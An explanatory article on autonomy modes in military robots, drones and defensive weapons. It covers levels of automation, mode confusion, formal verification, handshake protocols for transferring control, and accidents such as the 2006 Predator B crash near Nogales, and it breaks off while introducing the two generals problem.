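# Autonomy modes and the transfer of control between operators and military robots

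## What autonomy modes are and who is in control

Many military robots, drones and defensive weapons do some tasks by themselves and leave the rest to a person, and this division can change during a mission. An autonomy mode is a named setting that fixes which tasks the machine does by itself and which it leaves to a person. Who is in control depends on the machine's mode for each task and how quickly a person could change it.

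### One robot, several modes

Suppose a soldier is driving a small tracked robot down a village street from 200 metres away. She watches its camera feed and steers with two thumb sticks, and the robot stops if she lets go. This is remote control, in which the person looks, decides and steers, and the machine carries out her commands. On a straight stretch, she draws a route on a map and presses a button, and the robot then steers itself. She has made an upward transition, a change to a mode in which the machine does more by itself.

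Then a man steps out of a doorway into the robot's path. The soldier grabs the control sticks, the robot leaves route-following mode, and she brakes by hand. This is a downward transition, a change to a mode in which the person does more. It is also a takeover, because she resumes a task that the machine was doing. If she had instead pressed a pause button and let the robot continue along its route after the man passed, she would have used an override, which is a human command that cancels or replaces what the machine is doing, with or without a full takeover.

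The scene is invented, but Army engineers were measuring something like it two decades ago. The US National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) summarises a talk by Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory on experimental unmanned ground vehicles. In 600 kilometres of runs, the vehicles drove themselves for 93 percent of the distance at Fort Indiantown Gap, a training ground in Pennsylvania, and 96 percent in an urban area. Measured by time, the share was about 88 percent, and human interventions took one to three minutes. The difference suggests that the vehicles crawled or stood still while people fixed the problem. That delay is fine for a robot stuck in a thicket, but the man in the road needs the soldier to intervene within a second or two, and an average over 600 kilometres doesn't show whether she would.

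While the robot follows its route, the soldier has supervisory control. She sets the goal and monitors the robot, which carries out the task with its own sensors and computer. She may occasionally step in or give it a new goal. Under full machine control, the robot does the whole task, and no one directs it or can step in. For example, a robot that loses its radio link and drives itself back to its starting point is under full machine control while the link is down.

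The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that automation had been creating as ones with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Experiments on people who monitor machines have since shown that supervising in this way prepares them poorly for a sudden takeover.

### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents tend to describe the same arrangements with a different set of phrases. The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Paul Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume that he and Andrew Williams edited for NATO's transformation command, defines the phrases by what the person can do:

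- **In the loop:** the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. A robot that drives to each junction and waits for the soldier to choose a turning works this way.
- **On the loop:** the machine performs the function entirely by itself, but a person watches and can intervene if it fails.
- **Out of the loop:** the machine performs the function by itself and people are unable to intervene.

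Psychologists use "out of the loop" differently, to describe a person who has lost track of what the automation is doing. The soldier may be on the loop by design, with a working stop button, and still be out of the loop in the psychologist's sense because she has been reading the map for the last minute.

Each of these phrases applies to a single task rather than to a whole machine. An armed robot can drive itself along a road while its gun fires only when a soldier pulls a trigger. Designers have good reason to choose the mode for each task separately, since a wrong turn usually wastes a few minutes and a wrong shot can kill someone. Scharre calls it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. He also distinguishes the task from the machine's sophistication. Nobody would regulate a land mine and a toaster alike, though both run on simple mechanical switches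 and leave people out of the loop once somebody has set them.

A machine known for being remote-controlled can still be partly autonomous. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external control "at least in some areas of operation". They count the Predator drone as a robot, unlike a remote-controlled toy car, because it made some decisions by itself, such as navigation, even though a crew operated it from a distance.

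Some experimental evidence supports dividing a weapon's work in this way. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a test in which, under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots made larger tracking errors in the fully manual condition than under partial or full automation. But they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the study recommends on grounds of performance alone that pilots keep control of the final release. This suggests a reason besides ethics for keeping a person in control of firing, though one experiment does not settle how to divide work on a ground robot.

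### Two scales of autonomy

Long before armed drones were common, engineers wanted a way to say how much a machine was doing. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, and their report became known for a scale of ten levels. Most later writers use the shorter wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it. In paraphrase:

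1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
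9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for control, because at level 6 the operator's silence counts as approval rather than refusal. A distracted operator, or one whose radio link has failed, has then in effect agreed. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mainly in what the operator is told afterwards, which can help with the next decision but comes too late to change the current one.

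The scale describes a single decision that somebody can approve or veto, so it suits firing a missile much better than steering, which requires continuous small corrections. Level 6 includes a time limit but does not specify its length. A single number also does not distinguish a computer that finds targets from one that shoots at them.

Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this last fault by splitting a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation. In the case of the man in the road, the robot gathers information with a camera and a laser scanner, analyses it by classing the shape ahead as a person, decides to brake, and applies the brakes. A designer could automate all four functions. For the gun on the same robot, the designer might automate the gathering and most of the analysis, leave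 the decision entirely to the soldier, and let motors aim the gun once she has decided. The resulting profile has four values instead of the older scale's one, and describes a real weapon much better.

Neither scale describes the change from one level to another. A designer can use them to identify the robot's level before and after the man appeared, but not who started the change, how long it took, or who was steering in between. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, returned to part of this problem when he distinguished the level of automation from the authority to allocate tasks, meaning whether the person or the machine decides which of them does what. Two robots with the same levels can behave very differently if one changes level only on the operator's command and the other does so by itself.

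People who built such machines had met the problem early. A mechanical arm that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the late 1970s had a separate "takeover" state between computer control and manual control. The operator could take over by pulling on the control handle, but by then the arm had usually moved and no longer matched the handle's position. The system had to resolve the mismatch before the operator could work normally. The transition was therefore a distinct state with its own hazards, and the scale had no level for it.

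There are also broader doubts about levels. Scharre notes that writers' lists of levels rarely agree, and that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended dropping the idea altogether in 2012. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with their colleague David Kaber that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They object in part that the field has relied too much on constrained, artificial situations. The scales are still useful as vocabulary. For example, writing "level 6 for firing, level 1 for target approval" makes it easy to notice that a specification contradicts itself. But the scales deserve much less trust as predictions of what a person will do when a machine hands back control.

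### Situational awareness

How much the soldier can do with the sticks depends on what she knows when she takes them. This knowledge is usually called situational awareness. The usual definition, from the American human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels, which Puscas (2022) sets out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, such as a man, a doorway or the robot's speed. Level 2 is understanding what it means, for instance that the man is in the robot's path and has not noticed the robot. Level 3 is foreseeing what comes next, such as where the man and the robot will be in two seconds. These levels describe a person's knowledge and are unrelated to the ten levels of automation.

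Each level builds on the one below it, so a late start puts the operator behind on all three. If she looks up from the map as the man appears, she has to find him on the screen before she can judge his path. With a remote machine, she also perceives nearly everything through the interface, and a narrow camera angle can hide the man from her until he is in front of the tracks.

The soldier also needs to know whether the robot has detected the man and whether it is about to brake, because grabbing the sticks might cancel a stop already under way. Puscas lists three properties that an interface should make visible: observability (the operator can see the system's status), predictability (she can understand how it behaves) and directability (she can influence it). A large red stop button provides directability but very little observability or predictability.

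### Where the word "handshake" comes from

When control changes hands, both sides must agree on who has it. Engineers call the process of reaching this agreement a handshake, a term borrowed from data communication, where two devices exchange signals to establish that both are ready, and on what terms, before they send data. The whistles at the start of a call between old telephone modems were signals used to settle on a speed that both could handle.

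The best-known version opens a connection under the Transmission Control Protocol, one of the basic protocols of the internet, and takes three messages. Computer A asks to connect and gives a starting number for counting its data. Computer B confirms that it received this number and sends its own. Then A confirms B's number. With only two messages, B would have no evidence that its reply had arrived.

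A handshake between an operator and a robot is an exchange of messages or actions in which they agree on who controls what and each confirms it. For example, a soldier moves the sticks, the robot stops following its route and reports that it has done so, and her next steering command confirms that she is now driving. If the report is lost, she may believe that she has control when she does not, or the robot may stop steering before she has started. Over a link that can lose messages, whoever sends the last one cannot know that it arrived, and adding another only leaves the other side with the same uncertainty. Designers therefore have to choose what the robot does when a confirmation does not arrive.

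### May, can, and can in time

When people ask whether an operator "can" take back control, they may mean any of three things. They may be asking whether she is permitted to intervene under her orders and under rules such as the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems. They may be asking whether it is technically possible, which requires that her command can reach the machine and that the machine will obey it in its present mode. Or they may be asking whether she can intervene in time and with enough understanding to make things better.

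A yes to one of these questions is not evidence for a yes to the others. The soldier with the robot has permission to stop it for a man in the road, but she cannot do so when a wall blocks the radio signal. An engineer at a maintenance terminal may be technically able to stop a weapon but have no authority over it. The phrases about the loop do not help much here, because "on the loop" means only that a person watches and is able to intervene, without specifying how quickly.

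Defensive weapons show how wide the difference can be. Scharre counts at least 30 nations that have or are developing weapons that engage incoming rockets and missiles on their own under human supervision. The crews appear to have both the permission and the means to intervene: they can end an engagement, and because they sit next to the weapon, they can override it at the hardware level even if the software fails. But militaries use these weapons because an attack can leave people too little time to respond adequately. A supervisor may well have time to stop the weapon from firing at the next target, but may not have time to judge the current one.

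In 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. According to Puscas, the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but the displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and the operators lacked training for this kind of system. Puscas cites an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who concluded from experience with such systems that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. A ten-second veto is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but if the crew cannot use the ten seconds, the weapon works much as it would at level 7.

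## Designing modes that an operator can understand

To decide whether to take control from a robot, a soldier has to know what mode it is in and what it will do next. How hard this is depends largely on how many modes designers build, where each one ends, and whether the robot may change modes by itself.

### What defines a mode

A full description of a mode includes the tasks the machine performs, the limits on those tasks, the commands the operator can still give, the events that end the mode, and the mode that follows. A label such as "semi-autonomous" gives none of this information. The limits on tasks can cover area, time, speed and the release of weapons.

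The table describes a hypothetical armed vehicle that a soldier controls by radio, with a stick, a trigger and a screen. If the radio link fails, the vehicle switches to Hold, whatever mode it is in.

| Mode | What the machine does | Limits | What the soldier can command | What ends the mode | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Carries out stick and trigger commands | 20 km/h; the gun fires only while she pulls the trigger | Everything | She selects another mode | The mode she selected |
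| Route | Steers, sets its speed, stops for obstacles | 10 km/h; a 5-metre corridor along a drawn route; gun locked | A new route, a lower speed, any other mode | The route ends; the path stays blocked for 10 seconds; she moves the stick or selects another mode | Hold; Remote if she moved the stick; otherwise the mode she selected |
| Watch | Searches for targets, tracks them, aims the gun | No driving; a marked sector; 30 minutes; the gun fires only at a target she has approved | Approve or reject a target, change the sector, any other mode | 30 minutes pass, or she selects another mode | Hold, or the mode she selected |
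| Hold | Keeps the brakes on and the gun locked | No driving, no firing, no time limit | Any other mode | She selects another mode | The mode she selected |

Each name stands for a combination of settings. In Watch, the machine does nearly all of the searching and aiming but needs her approval to fire, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Like the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) divides each task into four stages with separate settings: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Its example is the last stage of landing a drone. The operator can fly the drone down by hand, the drone can land itself with no possibility of intervention, or it can land itself while the operator keeps the power to disconnect the autopilot. The two automatic landings would look the same until somebody tried to disconnect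 the autopilot.

The invented vehicle has a similar problem. Suppose a fallen branch stops it in Route. It stays in Route for ten seconds, ready to drive on as soon as the path clears, then switches to Hold and stays put until the soldier selects another mode. If a second soldier drags the branch away after eight seconds, he is standing in front of a vehicle that is about to move. After twelve seconds he would be safe, but the vehicle looks the same to him in both cases. The table is correct, but it doesn't show this danger because it describes each mode separately, and the danger comes from two modes looking alike.

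Filling in the table also reveals a case it doesn't cover. The soldier might approve a target just as the thirty minutes in Watch run out. The robot then switches to Hold, which locks the gun, but the table doesn't specify whether her approval still counts if she selects Watch again a minute later. A designer should probably make the approval lapse, because someone else may be standing where the target was.

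### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the machine is in one mode while it is in another, or misjudges what the current mode will do. Much of the early evidence comes from airliners, whose flight management systems can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing and have many modes for doing so. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that this flexibility requires the pilot to know more in order to choose the right mode, and then to keep track of which mode is active and what it is doing.

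Nadine Sarter and David Woods, specialists in how people work with automation, tested twenty airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 trainer on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of the pilots had flown the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Most handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach. Just before departure, the experimenters asked them how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, pushes the levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Sixteen of the twenty left out that step, so when they tried to take over, the autothrottle would have restored the power they had just removed.

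The pilots were answering a question rather than aborting a real takeoff, and some said they would have held the levers back by hand. Other results are harder to dismiss. When the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though the indications had disappeared from a display they were looking at.

An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that crews mostly discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, such as when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By then they have often lost some of the time available for a correction. The risk is greatest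 when the machine acts without a command immediately beforehand, its operators have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

All three seem to have been present when an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in a mode called "open descent", in which the engines were at idle and the crew's programmed altitude limits did not apply. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways, including by selecting a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target. In Sarter and Woods's interpretation, the pilot did this without realising how close he was to that target, so he did not expect the mode to change and missed it. The crew understood what had happened about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

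Mode changes that nobody commanded are the hardest to follow because the operator has taken no action that would prompt her to check the screen. When she presses a button, she knows what should happen and when to look, but a change that the machine makes by itself may depend on a timer, a sensor reading or a protection limit that she cannot see. If she loses track of the mode while the machine carries on by itself, she can also cause an accident by doing nothing, whereas with a device that responds only to commands, the mistake does no harm until she acts on it.

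*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes a ground robot at the Idaho National Laboratory with a "shared" mode, in which the robot drove itself and accepted occasional steering from a person. In a preliminary experiment, the robot also started a "get-unstuck" routine by itself whenever it was trapped. Some participants reported confusion, and video recordings showed people and robot fighting for control. The designers changed the mode so that the robot asked for permission first. Asking works when the robot can wait, as when it is stuck against a chair, but not when it is about to run into a man in the road. Designers therefore need to let the robot make some changes without asking, and have to make those changes easy to recognise.

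It is less certain how much mode confusion contributes to accidents. Woods and Sarter found that most of these breakdowns had no serious consequences in service, because experienced crews compensated for them. But they also found that an awkward interface creates more work when events speed up, which is when the crew has the least attention to spare. The second finding is more worrying for a weapon operator, whose emergencies are likely to be short.

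### Finding traps with a formal model

A designer can look for such traps before anybody operates the machine. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, by Degani and Heymann, describes a method that compares two models. One lists the machine's states and the events that move it between them. The other does the same for the operator's picture of the machine, which is simpler and lacks any event she cannot observe. The analyst feeds both models the same events and tracks the resulting pair of states. If the two states contradict each other, the analyst has found an error state. The method also detects blocking, in which the machine can make a change that has no counterpart in the operator's model.

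The blocked vehicle is small enough to check by hand. Its machine model needs three states:

- **Driving:** the vehicle is moving along its route. If something blocks the path, it goes to Waiting.
- **Waiting:** the vehicle has stopped but is still in Route. If the path clears, it goes back to Driving, and if ten seconds pass, it goes to Holding.
- **Holding:** the vehicle is in Hold. It goes back to Driving only when the soldier selects Route again.

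Suppose the soldier has a model with two states, Moving and Stopped, and believes that a stopped vehicle stays stopped until she restarts it. Two events are enough to prove her wrong:

| Event | Machine | Soldier's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Driving | Moving | Yes |
| Something blocks the path | Waiting | Stopped | Yes |
| The path clears | Driving | Stopped | No |

Her instructor might now teach her that the vehicle drives on when the path clears. This corrects the first error and creates another:

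| Event | Machine | Soldier's corrected model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Driving | Moving | Yes |
| Something blocks the path | Waiting | Stopped | Yes |
| Ten seconds pass, unseen | Holding | Stopped | Yes |
| The path clears | Holding | Moving | No |

No model with only these two states can be right, because the soldier observes the same events in both runs, a blockage and then a clear path, but the vehicle ends up driving in one and holding in the other. More training will not help her unless she counts the seconds. The designer could show the difference on the screen, or remove the timer so that every blockage leads straight to Hold. Removing the timer would make her first and simplest model correct, but she would have to restart the vehicle even after a brief blockage, such as a dog crossing the road.

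Real machines have too many states for this kind of table, so analysts use a model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach and prints the events that lead to a fault. In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied one to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. The checker found a sequence of events after which the aircraft would climb past the altitude where the pilot expected it to level off.

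*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews this line of work and describes formal verification as a way to prove whether a suitably scaled model has a desired property. The proof applies to the model, and the operator part of the model is weaker than the machine part because an analyst can copy the machine's states from its software but usually has to infer the operator's from a manual or a training course. The 737 pilots had different and partly wrong ideas about the same autothrottle, so a single operator model would have represented only some of them. A few could describe the relevant modes correctly after the flight but had not used that knowledge when asked about the aborted takeoff. A formal check would miss that failure because it assumes that people apply what they know.

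### How real systems name and limit their modes

Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, built a system that let one person manage several small wheeled robots. They planned five modes: full autonomy, goal-biased autonomy, waypoints, intelligent teleoperation and dormant. The modes differ in how long the operator can leave a robot alone. A teleoperated robot can be highly effective, but it fails soon after she turns to another one. A fully autonomous robot is less effective but keeps working without her. Only the operator could change a robot's mode, though each robot had some freedom within it. This rule prevents mode changes that the operator didn't request, but it also leaves a robot in trouble in the wrong mode until she notices.

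Aegis, the system that controls radars and missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, has modes that differ in how much of an engagement they automate. Scharre describes four of them in *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, the crew handles each engagement directly. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit the target and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the steps, but a person still has to act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself at anything that meets conditions set in advance, and the crew can intervene only to stop it.

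The names are a poor guide to who decides whether to fire. The most important difference among the modes is whether the crew must act to fire, as in Auto SM, or act to prevent firing, as in Auto-Special, yet both names begin with "Auto". A trained Aegis crew will know the difference, but someone relying on the labels could easily assume that Auto SM fires without a person. Expecting Auto-Special to wait for approval would be a much more dangerous mistake.

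There is less public information about the newest aircraft. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that it intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025, and Anduril followed with the YFQ-44A in October. Anduril said that its jet followed a mission plan, controlled its own flight and throttle, and returned to land at the push of a button, while an operator supervised without using a stick and throttle. In early 2026, General Atomics flew the YFQ-42A with mission software from Collins Aerospace, and an operator on the ground sent it commands.

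Fighter pilots would have to give such commands while flying their own aircraft. In an October 2025 demonstration, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone that served as a stand-in. All of these flights suggest a design in which people assign tasks and the aircraft does the flying. But company announcements of successful flights give little detail about the limits of each mode, what ends it or what the aircraft does next, which a pilot would need to know to predict its behaviour.

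### Few modes, many modes or a blend

The main argument for a few coarse modes is that people can learn them. A machine with four modes has up to 12 possible changes from one mode to another, and a machine with ten has up to 90. Fine-grained settings multiply faster still. In Saget and colleagues' illustration, one task has a single setting for observing, two each for orienting and deciding, and three for acting, which makes 12 combinations. Three independent tasks of that size would have 1,728, too many for anyone to rehearse. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots a certain number of basic modes and left them to learn the rest in service. One said that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off".

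The case for more modes is that different situations call for different ones. The Idaho robot's "safe" mode kept it from hitting obstacles but also from pushing open a door, so Bruemmer and colleagues kept a fully manual mode for such jobs. Experienced people seem to choose well among modes. When the 737 pilots had to join a course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 who had flown the aircraft in service first chose a quick setting on the control panel, while five of the six trainees chose a slower method that kept them typing with their heads down. This was only one task with few trainees, but it suggests that extra modes mainly help people who have had time to learn when each is useful.

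Treating a robot's many modes as steps toward full autonomy would be a mistake. In the NATO volume that Williams and Scharre edited, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez conclude that high autonomy is not necessarily desirable for many tasks and that the best solutions combine human and machine control.

Some designers avoid switching by blending the two continuously. Crandall and Goodrich's robots show how this works, because all their driving modes use the same voting scheme. Each robot has a ring of 16 sonars, which measure distance with sound. Whenever it chooses a heading, the operator's command counts as one vote with a weight of 1.4, and the seven sonars closest to the commanded direction vote as well. A sonar that measures more than 65 inches of free space votes for its own direction, with a weight of up to 1. A sonar that measures a distance *d* of 40 inches or less votes against it,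 with the value

*V* = *R* × (*d* − 40) / 40,

where *R* is 0.8 for the middle sonar and falls to 0.1 for the outermost ones. Between the two distances, a sonar has no effect. The robot adds all eight votes as arrows and heads in the direction of the sum, unless a separate safety check vetoes it.

Suppose the operator pushes the stick straight ahead with a magnitude of 1. A wall stands 20 inches away in front and to the right, and the left is open. The middle sonar votes −0.4, the three on the right vote −0.35, −0.2 and −0.05, and the three on the left vote 1, 0.45 and 0.1. With the operator's 1.4, the arrows add up to about 1.80 forwards and 1.11 to the left, so the robot turns about 32 degrees to the left of where she pointed. She has steered around a wall without changing modes. But if the "wall" was a curtain that she wanted to drive through, she has to work out why the robot turned away,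 and no mode indicator will show her the reason.

The first experiment by Bruemmer and colleagues supports giving the machine a large share of the driving in a short search. They gave 107 visitors to a science exhibition 60 seconds each to find up to five objects with a robot. Visitors whose robot drove itself and accepted corrections did better than those who steered a robot that only prevented collisions. But the visitors were novices with an average age of 14. Each used only one mode, so the result has no bearing on whether people can keep track of changes between modes.

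Blending is easier to understand when it follows a simple rule. The Idaho robot slowed down near obstacles and always stopped about two inches from them, whatever speed the operator commanded. An operator can learn that rule in a minute. For the armed vehicle, it seems sensible to blend steering this way within a mode but control firing through a few clearly separate modes, since a shot cannot be partly the soldier's decision.

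### Showing the current mode and the available changes

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design standard, sets a minimum. An automated system should keep users informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, warn them if they select a potentially unsafe mode, and allow manual override. For the blocked vehicle, intent is the most useful addition. A screen that showed only "Route" would be accurate but would leave the second soldier in danger. "Route: waiting, will drive when clear, Hold in 4 seconds" would show the operator what comes next and what would change it, though the soldier beside the branch would need a light or a sound on the vehicle.

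Such information can reach the operator by touch as well as on a screen. Bruemmer and colleagues marked blocked directions with red ovals next to a picture of the robot's wheels. Because people could overlook the ovals, the team also built a joystick that resisted movement towards an obstacle and vibrated if the operator kept pushing. She could then feel through the joystick that the robot was overriding her command.

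Recent research has moved to headsets that place information in a three-dimensional view. In *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control in Human-Robot Teaming*, Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) argue that the display should show how the person and the robot currently share control and which changes are available. It should distinguish a robot acting by itself from one waiting for approval or one that has restricted its own movement because its sensing is uncertain. They also want it to preview how a new command would alter the plan. Their position paper bases its argument on three scenarios, in nursing, remote handling and assembly, rather than on a test with users.

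In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system closer to a military control station, although its drones inspect buildings. The pilot wears a headset and sees a miniature model of the site with the drones flying over it. Each drone can inspect by itself, follow a route the pilot draws, or fly under manual control. When the pilot takes manual control of a drone, a yellow marker appears on it in the model and on a flat map, and "Manual" appears on a status board and the control panel. The pilot can fly only one drone manually at a time, while the others continue by themselves or hold position if they have a serious problem. In an earlier version, the view automatically turned, zoomed and followed the selected drone. Pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom.

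In FleetScape, a drone can still change modes without the pilot asking it to. When it finishes a route the pilot drew, it goes back to inspecting the nearest surface. The display shows progress along the route only while the pilot has that drone selected, so a pilot who is busy elsewhere may not see the change coming.

Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, tested the final version of the display in a simulator with 5, 10 and 15 drones. No soldiers took part, and the seven-minute task did not represent military missions. The experimenters paused the simulation to ask about the state of the drones, and the pilots' average score was 0.86 with 5 drones, 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. Their ratings of their own workload rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. In interviews, pilots said the display helped them move between watching the fleet and flying a single drone, but with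 15 drones one licensed pilot gave up on manual flying and preferred to "just let it go". Xu and colleagues did not compare the display with a version that lacked the mode markers, so the markers' effect on the scores is unknown.

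## How control passes between operator and robot

A display can show who controls a robot, but control passes only when the operator's station and the robot exchange messages. This exchange has to work even when the radio loses a message or the new operator's controls are in the wrong position.

### The steps of a handshake

Suppose a soldier on a roof is driving the hypothetical armed vehicle in Remote mode. It is about to pass behind a building, where her signal will fade, so a soldier at a gate further on will take over.

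1. The gate station requests control. It sends its identity, its authority and the task it wants, which is driving but not the gun. It also numbers the request, so that the vehicle can't mistake a delayed copy of an old request for a new one.
2. The vehicle checks the authority and reports its mode, its state and any pending commands. The state includes its speed, steering angle and brakes. A pending command might be a turn that the roof soldier has ordered but the vehicle has not yet made.
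3. The gate soldier matches his controls to the vehicle's state. If the vehicle is driving straight ahead at 10 km/h, his stick has to command roughly the same, and his station sends no acceptance until it does.
4. The vehicle transfers control. It replaces "roof" with "gate" in its record of who is driving, and from then on it ignores steering commands from the roof.
5. Both sides confirm. The vehicle reports the change to both stations, and the gate soldier's first steering command confirms that he is driving.
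6. If an expected message does not arrive in time, the vehicle goes to a known state. For this vehicle, that is Hold, with the brakes on and the gun locked.

The same procedure can be written as a small state machine. In the table, the "present controller" is whoever is listed as controller in the vehicle's record, and the time limits are only examples.

| State | Who controls | Event | Next state |
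|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Present controller | Another station makes a valid request | Matching |
| Held | Present controller | It sends nothing for half a second | Hold |
| Matching | Present controller | The new controller's inputs match | Confirming |
| Matching | Present controller | Five seconds pass without a match | The state before the request |
| Matching | Present controller, if a station | It sends nothing for half a second | Hold |
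| Confirming | New controller | Its first command arrives | Held |
| Confirming | New controller | Half a second passes without a command | Hold |
| Hold | The vehicle's own computer | A station makes a valid request | Matching |

The design has two invariants, conditions that must hold in every state and during every change: the vehicle never has more than one controller, and its controller is always known. Both hold because of how the vehicle records its controller. The record holds exactly one name. It starts with the vehicle's own computer, and every row of the table either keeps the name or replaces it in a single step, so the record is never blank. If the stations kept the record instead, each could list itself as the controller, and the vehicle would follow whichever command arrived last.

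### The Predator B crash near Nogales

Skipping the matching step caused a Predator B drone to crash near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was using the aircraft to patrol the border at night. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and either could fly the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains that the same lever did different jobs on the two consoles. On the console that was flying the aircraft, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and was usually in the middle position.

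When his console froze, the pilot moved to the camera operator's console and switched control to it. The checklist required him to push that console's lever forward before switching, but he didn't consult it. The lever was still in its middle position, which closed the fuel valve once the console took control, and the engine stopped.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console's head-up display did not normally show engine data. A lower screen did, but it also showed a lot of other information and did not rank warnings by urgency, and the ground station used the same warning tone for every fault. He could not tell whether the camera console had frozen too, so he sent the aircraft onto the route it was programmed to fly if it lost contact. Without engine power, it sank until the terrain cut off the radio link, and it crashed within 100 yards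 of a house, though nobody was hurt. Recorded data showed that the camera console had been working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

The NTSB put the missed checklist first in its statement of probable cause, along with the absence of a flight instructor whom the agency's rules required. But its findings suggest the design was at least as much to blame. In July 2004, the engine of a similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard had shut down in the same way when its crew switched positions, though they restarted it. At Nogales, the logbook listed nine console freezes in three months, two of them earlier on the day of the crash. After the last freeze, staff swapped the main circuit boards of the two consoles and launched the aircraft. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such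 lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* identified many further latent errors that the NTSB had not addressed.

A design change proposed after the crash would have blocked the transfer while the levers' positions did not match. The NTSB could not judge the change because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. Such a block would probably have prevented the accident, but it should compare the new lever with the aircraft's fuel valve rather than with the old lever, because a frozen console may send no lever position or an outdated one.

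### One lost message and the two generals

The handshake between the soldier on the roof and the soldier at the gate can also fail when neither makes a mistake. In this run, the vehicle is moving at 10 km/h and the radio loses one message.

| Time | Event | Vehicle's record | Roof display | Gate display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The gate requests the driving | Roof | Driving | Requested |
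| 2.0 s | The gate's controls match and its acceptance arrives | Gate | Driving | Waiting |
| 2.1 s | The vehicle's confirmation reaches the roof, but the gate's copy is lost | Gate | Released | Waiting |
| 2.5 s | Half a second has passed without a command from the gate | Vehicle, in Hold | Released | Waiting |
| 2.6 s | The vehicle's next report reaches both stations | Vehicle, in Hold | In Hold | In Hold |

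Between 2.1 and 2.5 seconds, neither soldier believes he or she is driving. The vehicle covers about 1.4 metres in the half-second before it starts to brake, and without the timeout it would keep going. Both invariants hold throughout because the record always lists exactly one controller, but for part of that time the listed controller does not know he has control.

No number of confirmations would be enough, as a puzzle about two generals shows. The computer scientist Jim Gray put it in this form in 1978. The generals want to attack a city from opposite sides and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

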